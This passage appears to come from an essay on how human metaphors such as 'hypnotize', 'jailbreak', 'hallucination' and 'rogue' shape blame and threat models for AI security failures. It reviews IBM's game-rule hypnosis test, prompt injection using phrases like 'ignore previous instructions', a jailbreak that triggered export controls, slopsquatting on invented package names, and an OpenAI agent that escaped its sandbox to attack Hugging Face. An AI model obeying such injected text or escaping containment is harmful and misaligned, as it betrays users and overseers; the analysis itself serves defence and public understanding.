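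Hou and colleagues also tested whether people pick up human terms from what they read. Participants wrote a short description of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human terms in each. The researchers report "strong evidence" that people used more of them after the warning articles, but the Bayes factor they give (BF10 = 2.671) is inconclusive by their own convention. In the next paragraph, they describe a slightly larger figure, BF01 = 2.893, as weak evidence. Unless the first figure is a misprint, the experiment does not establish that reading warnings makes people describe chatbots in more human terms.

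### Blame for a particular event

Two earlier experiments on products agree with the main result. Inie and colleagues tested descriptions of invented AI systems and found no overall increase in trust. The type of product seemed to matter more than whether the description was human-like. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested whether people judge the AI in cars differently when it is labelled "trustworthy" instead of "reliable". Hou and colleagues report that this experiment also found no overall effect on judgments. Both experiments suggest that the effect may vary with the technology and the exact words.

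Experiments in which people judge a specific event have produced different results. The best known began with a portrait made with a machine-learning program, which the auction house Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. Christie's advertised it as "not the product of a human mind". A French art collective had chosen the image, printed it and put it up for sale, apparently after making it with code by a teenage artist named Robbie Barrat, who got none of the money.

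Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, gave about 320 people a story based on this case. Half read about an AI tool used by a human artist, and half read about an AI artist. Those who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning program more responsible for the result, and the human artist less. When dividing $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, they also assigned more to the technologist and less to the artist. The results were similar whether the story ended with a successful auction or a penalty for breaking copyright law.

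Describing the AI as an agent took responsibility away from the person who had used it, but some of it went to the person who had built it. This only partly matches what critics of human terms would predict. An AI company could gain or lose from this shift, depending on its role. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had both built the models and run the test.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested the effect on companies more directly. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. In the story, several people went to hospital and one died. One version said Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other focused more on the company and said the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated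 the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100.

Petersen and Almor conclude that the first version led students with little experience of AI to blame the AI more, and led students in general to blame the company less. The average scores show almost no sign of either effect. Blame for the AI averaged 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. Blame for the company averaged 72.1 in the first and 69.3 in the second, so students blamed the company slightly more in the first version, the opposite of what Petersen and Almor conclude.

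The researchers argue that the averages mean little because so many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and they rely instead on a statistical model that accounts for each student's experience of AI. That approach is legitimate, but the medians show no shift either. The model's main results only just reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.032 and 0.036), and the sample was small and consisted mostly of students with little experience of AI. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone uses it to argue that active verbs protect companies.

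The evidence that grammar affects blame is better when the subject is a person. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment in which readers blamed a Mrs Smith more for a fire, and held her liable for more of the cost, if "she toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated it. Results for machines are less consistent. In one study, factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when the text called it Paul and described it as waiting patiently. A later study with technology students, using somewhat different methods, didn't find this. Petersen (2025) reports in a doctoral dissertation that describing AI as an agent can make it seem more responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones.

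The way researchers ask about blame also affects the answer. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarizes research by the psychologist Joo on how people assign blame when they see an AI as having a humanlike mind. They tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame between the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. This is partly arithmetic, since when the shares must add up to 100%, any blame given to the AI has to come from somebody else. A court that apportions damages has to divide blame this way, but a newspaper reader can blame the AI without blaming the company any less.

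### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments asked about different things. Epstein and colleagues described an AI and then asked who was responsible for what it had produced. Hou and colleagues had people read about language models in general, and then asked about a restaurant's chatbot or a maths teacher's AI-generated course material. Their experiment was a much harder test because the wording had to change how readers thought about AI as a whole, and readers then had to apply that view to an unrelated case. The two results are compatible if human terms affect how people judge the event they are reading about but have little influence on their general opinions of AI.

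The studies also changed the text in different ways. Hou and colleagues altered verbs and sentence structure across several pages but not the content. Epstein and colleagues changed the AI's part in the story from tool to artist. This is closer to what Brugman and colleagues call a metaphorical concept. In political experiments, metaphorical concepts had a larger average effect than metaphorical words. Readers might reasonably assign responsibility differently if they thought the human artist had done less of the work.

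Hou and colleagues' use of rankings could also have hidden a small change, because someone who shifts a tenth of the blame from the developer to the AI may still rank them in the same order. But people had to compare the parties to rank them, so a large shift of blame should have changed the rankings. The developer's average rank, close to 2 on the scale from 1 to 3, moved by no more than about 0.05 in any group.

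Hou and colleagues' experiment deserves the most weight on general opinions about AI because it has the most carefully matched texts and was the only one designed to measure evidence for no effect. The evidence is mixed on blame for a particular incident, which matters more in security news. Epstein and colleagues' result is fairly convincing about how people judge AI art, but it dates from before most people had used a chatbot. By early 2026, 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used one. Many had presumably formed their own idea of what chatbots are, so a journalist's choice of verb may influence them less.

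That familiarity also limits what the newer experiment can show. All its participants had already spent years surrounded by human descriptions of AI, and reading seven pages of plain language was unlikely to undo that. The experiment therefore compared people whose total exposure to human wording differed only slightly. It can't show what people would think if newspapers had never used such terms, or how another year of headlines about rogue agents will affect their views.

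Participants received $16.50 and knew they would have to answer questions about the text, so they probably read more carefully than people who glance at a headline on a phone. The sample was young, with a median age of 37, and leaned Democratic. The matched articles were explainers and did not involve a victim, an attack or a company under suspicion.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of the words "hallucinate", "jailbreak" or "rogue". A test for security news would describe one real incident in two ways and ask readers who was responsible. Readers would rate each party's responsibility separately and also divide the blame between the parties. The test would also ask what they thought the program had been told to do and how it got out. Hou and colleagues have published their texts, questions and data, so another team could keep most of their method and replace the explainers with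 a report on the Hugging Face attack.

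## Whether the words misdescribe the attack

Until somebody runs that test, another way to judge the words is to compare published stories with the attacks they covered. A threat model specifies who attacks, by what route, how long the effect lasts and who suffers, and a metaphor can lead a reporter to get any of these wrong. But some errors come from researchers exaggerating their results or reporters being careless, and dropping the metaphor wouldn't fix those.

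| Failure | Attacker | Route | How long it lasts | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, as IBM tested it | The chatbot's user | Game rules typed into a chat | One conversation | Nobody, because the user was the researcher |
| Jailbreak | The chatbot's user | A request that gets past the model's refusals | Until the developer blocks the technique | Anyone the user harms with the output |
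| Prompt injection by a third party | A stranger | Text in a web page, email or document | While the text remains in the conversation | The system's user or operator |
| Invented software packages, a kind of hallucination | Whoever registers the invented name | A package that a programmer installs | Until someone finds and removes the package | The programmer and the software's users |

"Rogue" is missing from the table because an agent can exceed its limits with or without an attacker.

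### What IBM tested

The hypnosis story began with *Unmasking hypnotized AI*, a post Chenta Lee wrote for IBM's Security Intelligence website in August 2023. Lee tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and two smaller models, mpt-7b and mpt-30b. He told the models to play a game in which they had to give the opposite of the right answer, keep the game secret, and start it again if anyone managed to leave. IBM reported that ChatGPT kept playing "while the user is in the same conversation", even if the user restarted the browser and came back to it.

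GPT-4, the more capable model, was in some ways easier to hypnotize than the others, although "hypnotized" suggests a weak will. It could follow more layers of games within games. According to Axios, it was also the only model that understood the rules well enough to give wrong advice about handling a cyberattack, such as paying the ransom. The attack depends on the model being good at following instructions, so making a model immune might also make it less useful.

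Lee typed the rules and received the bad advice himself, so the experiment had no victim. To attack somebody else, he would have had to get his rules into that person's conversation, and he didn't test any way of doing so. IBM listed three possible routes. An attacker might use a phishing email to replace the victim's model or intercept its traffic, an employee might plant the instructions, or someone might corrupt the model's training data. IBM thought the last was the likeliest and most worrying, but the experiment demonstrated a different technique. IBM presented as a main finding that its method worked without any tampering with data.

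The most alarming claim in IBM's summary was that hypnosis had made models "leak confidential financial information of other users". Lee had asked ChatGPT to play a bank's virtual agent and to act as though it forgot each customer when the next one arrived. A hidden command then made it repeat the earlier "transactions", which were already in the same conversation. The bank was fictional, and ChatGPT revealed nothing about its other users. IBM itself introduced this and its other examples as "hypothetical attack scenarios".

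A sensible worry lay behind the role-play. A bank might save computing time by reusing one session for several customers, which would leave one customer's details in the text when the next began typing. But that is a flaw in the bank's software, and a customer might get someone else's details without "hypnotizing" the model.

Near the end of the post, Lee called the risk "currently low" and thought such attacks unlikely to "scale effectively".

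### What the coverage got wrong, and why

Axios, which had the story as an exclusive, said in its headline that IBM had tricked ChatGPT "into hacking". ChatGPT had written malicious code and given bad advice, but it hadn't hacked anything. Further down, Axios described the threat more accurately than most outlets, explaining that hackers would need to set up their own model and get people to use it, "which would be quite the feat". India TV's headline, *AI chatbot ChatGPT easily hypnotized for hacking, researchers find*, combined the two most dramatic words, "hypnotized" and "hacking", and added "easily".

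Gizmodo wrote that the chatbots "Will Convince Users to Pay Ransoms and Drive Through Red Lights". The only user was a researcher who knew the rules of the game. Gizmodo reported the leak of financial data as fact in its first sentence, then wrote much later that criminals could "theoretically" do this to a bank. It left out IBM's statement that the risk was low. El Atillah, in Euronews, also reported the leak as fact and described the chatbots as "convincing drivers" to run red lights, though no drivers took part. But the Euronews article quoted the statements that the attack was limited to one conversation and that the risk was low.

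The worst mistake about the attack itself appeared a month later. DailyAI's *IBM researchers hypnotize LLMs to deliver malicious advice* (2023) said that the models went on misbehaving "even in subsequent chats", although it also quoted Lee's statement that the effect lasted for one conversation. DailyAI seems to have assumed that the rule about restarting the game also applied to new chats. It then called for a "reset override command" that would make a model disregard earlier instructions, although opening a new chat already did this.

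These errors have different causes. The false claim of a leak came from IBM. VPNOverview, a site about privacy software, put the leak in its headline and quoted IBM's summary as support. Reporters would have found the role-play if they had read the whole post, so they share the blame. But a plainer verb wouldn't have prevented the error, because the claim would have been just as false if IBM had written that it "instructed" ChatGPT to leak other users' data. The headlines about hacking and red lights are ordinary exaggeration that presents a demonstration as a prediction or a crime.

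The metaphor is more likely to have caused the mistake in DailyAI's case. Many people associate hypnosis with suggestions that outlast the trance, and DailyAI wrote that IBM had put the models "into a state". People also tend to talk about ChatGPT as one individual. A bank clerk hypnotized on Monday would still be hypnotized when serving Tuesday's customers, but the instructions in one ChatGPT conversation don't affect anybody else's. (Some chatbots now save notes from one conversation for use in the next, which could carry an instruction over, but Lee didn't test that.) Still, Axios, Gizmodo and El Atillah used the same metaphor without making this mistake, and wording that doesn't mention hypnosis, such as "IBM tricked ChatGPT", could also lead to it.

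The clearest case against the metaphor comes from a marketing blog. HubSpot's *How IBM Researchers Hypnotized ChatGPT into Ignoring Safety Guardrails* imagined a hacker who "convinces the bot to not start a new chat session" for each customer of a bank. But ordinary software normally starts the sessions, and persuading the chatbot has no effect on that software. HubSpot described a fault in the bank's software as a weakness in the bot's character. A bank that believed this account would try to make its bot harder to persuade, when it should be checking how its software separates customers.

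IBM later published on its website Owen-Jackson's *The dangers of anthropomorphizing AI*, which argues that people become more vulnerable to fraud the more they think of algorithms as people. He is concerned with assistants that have names, voices and personalities, and doesn't mention IBM's own talk of "hypnotizability".

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

No reliable filter exists for jailbreaks or for prompt injections. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against one or the other. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost every attack. When attackers could keep adjusting their attempts, more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, and a group of 500 human competitors beat all 12. Because companies can't rely on filters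 to block both kinds of attack, they can't ignore the difference between them. They have to limit what an attacker can gain, and to do that they need to know who the attacker is.

Some experts also merge the two terms. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, the researcher Schulhoff (2024) admitted that he had considered jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, notes that the standard OWASP and MITRE attack catalogues still classify it that way. In IBM's *When AI chatbots break bad*, Lee compared a new jailbreak with earlier "prompt injection attacks". This confusion comes from experts grouping attacks by technique and has little to do with the human image in "jailbreak". Both kinds of attack steer a model with text, and they overlap. Willison notes that developers put many safety rules in the system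 prompt, so a user's text that overrides those rules can reasonably be called either.

But merging them can leave a buyer with the wrong protection. Willison gives the example of a company that buys a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. The detector may catch a user who puts a request for a weapon recipe inside a story about a grandmother, but miss an email asking the company's AI assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outsider. That email contains nothing forbidden, and the assistant's owner might send the same request, so it is an attack only because someone else wrote it.

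Willison has also met people who dismiss prompt injection because they dislike censorship. They want a model that answers everything and assume that protection against injection means more refusals. But prompt injection can let a stranger read a user's email, which even people who want no refusals should object to.

When Willison drew this distinction in March 2024, he thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. Models have since become much better at hacking, and a jailbreak can now alarm a government. On 12 June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Most had to wait until July to regain access. The order followed a report by Amazon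 researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

For a while the press couldn't tell which jailbreak had caused the order. SiliconANGLE (2026) first linked it to the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had got malicious answers from Fable 5 within hours. After two more days, they could sometimes make it carry out several malicious actions in a row. SiliconANGLE added that the Wall Street Journal had named Amazon instead.

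Amazon's finding was much milder, at least in the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review some faulty code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. She argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders do such work every day. Fortune (2026) noted that the same ability could help attackers.

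It was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since a user got help that the developer had set the system to refuse. But a prisoner is either in jail or out, so the word doesn't show how much this user had gained. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests it blocks as a precaution, narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. It puts Amazon's in the minor category. Every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the only exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although Moussouris reached a similar one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued on calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak.

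The officials' reasoning works equally well with "bypass", so it would be unfair to blame the word for it. A complete bypass would also have been serious, because Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it still requires and how easily others could find it. Reporters can already ask about these things. Anthropic's new filter for Amazon's technique stops it more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

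### Faults that share the name "hallucination"

"Jailbreak" is vague about degree, while "hallucination", as Brookings pointed out, covers several different faults. *PackMonitor* (2026) mentions the usual division into factuality errors, which are wrong about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from a source. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday, looking up the date would correct the error. If it adds a claim to its summary of a contract, the remedy is to compare the summary with the contract. Neither error needs an attacker, and news stories about hallucination seldom have reason to mention one.

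Invented software packages do make attacks possible. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and publish malicious code under it, and a programmer who trusts the model's advice will install it. The attacker doesn't have to contact the programmer or tamper with the model.

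The main study of the problem, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), covered 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, the rates run from 3.6% to 5.0%, and DeepSeek's open model is no worse than the commercial ones. Churilov tested the models in April, without letting them search for packages, so newer models and agents that can search may do better.

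The word "hallucination" most misdescribes the danger because a person's hallucination is private and nobody else can predict it, whereas all five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials or overextended the same naming habits. Random errors would be little use to an attacker, but an attacker who can predict an invented name can register it in advance, and that one name could catch customers of several AI companies.

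So far attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names. People registered 25 of 2,282 such names within about six months, and some of those people may have been researchers or defenders. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake during this period. People registered the names on it no more often than the others, but the study could have detected only a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

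Even in this narrow field, researchers have counted different things as hallucinations. Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave rates about a quarter higher. The largest single reason was that they counted some correct code in which a package's name differs from the name used for it inside a program. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study with 300 prompts, half of the names that the detector flagged belonged to real packages that were poor imitations of well-known ones. Checking whether a package exists will catch an invented name, but someone has to judge the package itself to catch an imitation.

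General methods for reducing hallucination don't necessarily work here either. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several on models that included some very small ones. Without any defence, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named didn't exist. Giving the models relevant documents to work from cut this to 11.5%, but DoLa, a technique designed to make models more factual, raised it to 32.3%.

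*PackMonitor* proposes checking package names while the model is writing them. This is possible because a registry has a complete list of its packages, whereas nobody has a complete list of true statements. The check can catch a name the model has invented, but not after an attacker has registered that name, because it is then on the list.

Security specialists have a better word for the attack, "slopsquatting", coined by Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Andrew Nesbitt then popularized it on Mastodon, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). "Slop" is a rude name for poor AI output, and squatters occupy property that isn't theirs. This is also a human metaphor, but the squatter stands for the attacker, not the AI.

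In one of IBM's hypnosis scenarios, Lee instructed ChatGPT to include a made-up package in its code and warned that an attacker could publish malware under that name. Models were later found to invent packages without any such instruction, so the danger was real but didn't depend on hypnosis.

### A database and a fast-food worker

Comparisons between two pieces of software can also mislead, which suggests that human metaphors are not the main source of confusion. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection, a database attack, "dangerous". It implies that prompt injection also has a permanent fix, so a manager who relies on the comparison may buy a product, install it and consider the matter settled. David C tells readers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection.

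His employer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had encouraged the comparison. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C still finds the historical comparison useful. SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after companies had put databases behind most of their websites without protecting them. He fears that companies are now doing the same with language models.

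David C prefers the human image of a confusable deputy, which leads to better advice. Someone with an easily confused deputy would limit what the deputy may sign. David C therefore recommends that designers assume an attacker can use any tool they give the model, and that they restrict those tools with ordinary software. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The description should include the word "inherently", though, because programmers can fix the classic confused deputy.

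In January 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan used a more everyday comparison. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* opens with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, but a language model might comply. Schneier and Raghavan use the comparison mainly to explain where it fails. A worker knows what the job is and who is asking, notices when something feels wrong, and can ask the boss. A model has only text, and can't tell whether it is really running a restaurant or taking part in a test. They write that it doesn't "know" this, and ask readers to "forgive the anthropomorphizing".

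They also admit that people fall for such tricks. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. They advise building a system that handles only food orders and passes everything else to a manager, which is close to David C's advice about the deputy.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a threat model. Schneier and Raghavan call models "gullible" and "naive". Employers usually train gullible staff, so readers might expect the same to work on a model, though Schneier and Raghavan say that general safeguards are impossible with today's technology. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, encouraged a similar expectation in October 2025. He wanted people to trust the company's browsing agent as they would their most "security-aware colleague", but conceded that prompt injection was still unsolved. Willison objected that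 an AI system, unlike a colleague, faces no consequences for abusing that trust.

The other weakness of the drive-through comparison is that the thief is the customer. The essay likewise defines prompt injection as an attack typed by a user, and its examples include jailbreaks, so a reader would not learn that the user may be the victim. An office assistant who obeys every letter that arrives for the boss would better illustrate that risk to the user.

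Plain language can mislead in the same way. Meta's proposed rule for AI agents contains no metaphor. Under the rule, until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should do at most two of three things: process text from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. Willison praised the rule but noticed that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

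## What earlier computer-security metaphors did to law and policy

A misleading picture of an attack does more harm if lawmakers act on it. The language of rogue agents is too recent for anyone to trace its effect on the law, but people have described computer security in terms of burglary, disease and war for more than forty years. Four episodes are documented well enough to examine what officials did and to ask whether they would have done the same if they had heard the facts in plainer language.

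### WarGames and the computer-crime law

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly launches a real nuclear war to win it. *Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay in the journal electronic book review, says the film took in almost $80 million and cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who wrote that every major American news organization asked officials whether the plot could happen. Few homes had modems, and Schulte, quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (2016), says that most Americans learned about the internet from films and news before they used it. Most readers of stories about AI agents are in a similar position today.

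The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* gives the popular account of what followed, based on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. President Reagan saw the film, asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen, and heard a week later that it could. Six anti-hacking bills went before Congress that year, and in 1986 Reagan signed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main American law against hacking.

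Congress was working on computer crime long before *WarGames*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer Crime* (1986), a chapter written for Congress, dates congressional interest to the mid-1970s. By then an insurance fraud had used a computer to generate $2.1 billion in fictitious policies, and government auditors had found 69 computer-related crimes in federal programmes. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill in 1977, and Florida passed a computer crime law the next year. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a similar bill in September 1982, eight months before the film was first shown.

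The White House doesn't seem to have taken the lead on computer crime legislation either. In the memo *Computer Crime Legislation*, Roberts (1984), a White House lawyer who later became Chief Justice, passed on a Justice Department warning that Representative William Hughes planned to take up his own bill on 26 April unless the administration sent one first.

A real event is another possible explanation, besides the film. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that young people from Milwaukee calling themselves the 414s had got into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a New York cancer hospital and other places. The two causes are hard to separate because the hackers had named an account at Los Alamos "Joshua", after the password in the film.

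The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) describes hearings in the autumn of 1983 at which a subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* and questioned Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. Asked when he had first doubted that his hacking was right, he said, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." He also told the subcommittee that common sense would have prevented most of the break-ins. The hackers had entered the Los Alamos system with a default password, printed in the manufacturer's manual, that nobody had changed.

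The film did not determine what these politicians thought. Their report complained that the media "consistently" focused on hackers when the greatest threat came from people authorized to use the computers. It recommended a national commission, better staff training and stricter clearance for federal workers.

The separate House report on Hughes's bill also mentions the film. It quotes a representative of Telenet, a data network company, who called *WarGames* a "realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities" of a home computer. The remark concerns a computer's ability to dial telephone numbers, which the film portrayed fairly, and doesn't endorse the nuclear plot, though people sometimes cite it as proof that Congress legislated in response to a film.

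The most memorable character in WarGames is a machine that talks, pursues a goal and won't stop playing, yet Congress legislated about people who break into computers, as the boy in the film does, and not about such machines. This is weak evidence against the fear that a vivid story about a machine with a will of its own will distract lawmakers from people. It is weak because no such machine existed in 1983, whereas AI agents have now broken into real companies.

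The idea of trespass may have influenced the law's content more than the film did. Witnesses compared hacking to joyriding in a stolen car. The encyclopedia article *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984* quotes the House report on the 1984 bill as saying that hackers could "trespass into both private and public computer systems". According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Hughes deliberately built his bill around trespass, meaning unauthorized access to certain information. Ribicoff's bill had also covered fraud, theft and damage committed with a computer.

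The trespass metaphor fits outsiders better than insiders, such as a dishonest bank clerk who already has access. The law tried to cover people who exceeded the access they had been given, but courts argued for decades about what that meant. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that the law doesn't cover people who look up information they are entitled to see, even for a corrupt purpose. The comparison with trespass may have contributed to this difficulty. Hughes also had a practical reason to keep his bill narrow, since earlier bills had stalled partly because members of Congress feared giving the federal government too much power over ordinary crime.

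*WarGames* probably affected the timing of the law. The Office of Technology Assessment thought publicity about hackers was part of the motivation "to finally take action", though it called the significance of teenage hackers "overblown". Bloombecker (1986), in *Computer Crime Update*, an article for prosecutors, credits both the film and the Milwaukee break-ins with drawing attention to the problem. By 1986, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) cited the 414s and a survey of losses. The evidence is stronger that the film led to a presidential directive of September 1984 on the security of government computers, because Kaplan traces that directive to a question Reagan asked after seeing it. TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* dates the screening to 4 June 1983.

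### Worms, viruses and hygiene

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. It deleted nothing, but a design mistake made many machines run so many copies that they became unusable. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected machines was a guess, a tenth of the 60,000 computers then thought to be online. Official estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

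Programmers argued about whether to call Morris's program a worm or a virus. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology preferred "virus" in its 1989 report, *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The government treated the event as both an emergency and a crime. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future incidents. Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he became the first person convicted of a felony under it.

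The event is enough to explain both responses, because part of the internet had stopped working and the people trying to repair it had struggled to reach one another. The conviction also counts against the idea that impersonal language protects the people responsible. Nobody is to blame for an ordinary epidemic, but Morris was convicted even though people described his program as an infection. An appeals court ruled in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage. However, he was one student whose name was known, and a company with lawyers might do better.

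Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked in August how OpenAI's incident differed from the Morris worm, which was also "an experiment that escaped the lab", and why nobody was charging the company under the same Act. The comparison is useful because it draws attention back to the people who ran the experiment. But "escaped the lab" is a metaphor from biology, and it fits Morris badly. The law depends on intent, and Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and released it on purpose, whereas OpenAI ran its agents in a sandbox that was supposed to contain them.

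Schneier also asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company. He thinks the attack would then have been an international crisis. If he is right, the owner's nationality affects the political response more than a journalist's choice of verb.

The Michelangelo virus of 1992 is a better test of disease language, because little of the predicted damage occurred. The virus was set to destroy data on infected personal computers on 6 March, the artist's birthday. The most alarming estimate came from John McAfee, who sold antivirus software. Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* reports that his estimate fell from five million computers in early February to one million on 2 March, then became "anywhere from 50,000 to five million". Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* puts the number that failed on 6 March at 5,000 to 10,000.

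Smith examined the coverage soon afterwards in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, written for a journalism review. The Washington Post had announced a "Deadly Virus". After the event, Reuters reported that the "Black Death" had turned out to be more like a common cold, and the Associated Press, which had described a "mugger hiding in the closet", now called the virus an "electronic prank". Many articles barely mentioned that the people making the forecasts sold antivirus software. McAfee told Smith that he had always given a range and that reporters had used the highest figure.

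Some reporters said their warnings had saved people's data, but this can't account for much of the gap. For five million infections to end in 10,000 failures, people would have had to clean 99.8% of the infected machines or leave them switched off. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a security consultancy, said he had told reporters in advance to expect no more than 10,000 infections worldwide. McAfee's later figure of 10,000 was itself rough. He had counted calls from victims and guessed that they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls.

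The scare led to a rush to buy antivirus software, and Smith describes no new law. The forecast of five million is enough to explain the rush, and would have been frightening without the comparison to disease. The comparison did, however, make one ordinary request for evidence sound reckless. When a USA Today reporter asked for a working sample of the virus, McAfee refused and said it would be like handing over a biological virus to someone who "wanted to play with it". Researchers can study a computer virus safely on a machine with no connection to others.

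The disease metaphor may also have drawn attention to the wrong people. Advice about computer hygiene is addressed to users, who should scan their disks as they would wash their hands. McAfee complained to Smith that large, respected companies had shipped the virus with new computers and software, and that the press had largely ignored this more important problem. A comparison with contaminated food would have kept the idea of disease but directed attention to the manufacturers.

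### Cyber Pearl Harbor

American officials and consultants have warned of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor since 1991. The phrase compares a future attack on computers with Japan's surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet in 1941, which brought the United States into the Second World War. It implies a foreign enemy, a sudden strike, physical destruction and a military response.

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traced the Pearl Harbor comparison through 25 years of American debate. Its meaning stayed largely the same, and the people using it were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. Government officials did the most to spread it, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. *Analogy and authority in cyberterrorism discourse*, a study of 31 news outlets, quotes a similar complaint by the political scientist Michael Stohl. He wrote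 that when the media report officials' warnings, they don't always separate threats that are possible or probable from those that are neither.

This reverses what critics of AI language usually assume, which is that journalists choose a misleading word and lawmakers pick it up from them. If officials supply the metaphor, it may reflect what they already wanted. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, gave the best-known warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor in October 2012, while asking Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill. Even this dramatic comparison from a powerful official did not win over enough senators, and the Senate blocked the bill a month later.

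The more serious criticism is that the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" focused the country on the wrong threat. In 2016 Russia interfered in the presidential election by stealing and publishing emails and spreading propaganda, without any physical destruction. Lawson and Middleton report that many people have since blamed the fixation with catastrophe for drawing attention away from such threats. They warn in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (C4ISRNET, 2019) that relying on the phrase could "undermine our ability to identify and respond effectively" to other threats. Valeriano raised a similar objection when people applied it to the SolarWinds hack, a spying operation discovered in 2020 that caused nothing like the death and destruction of 1941.

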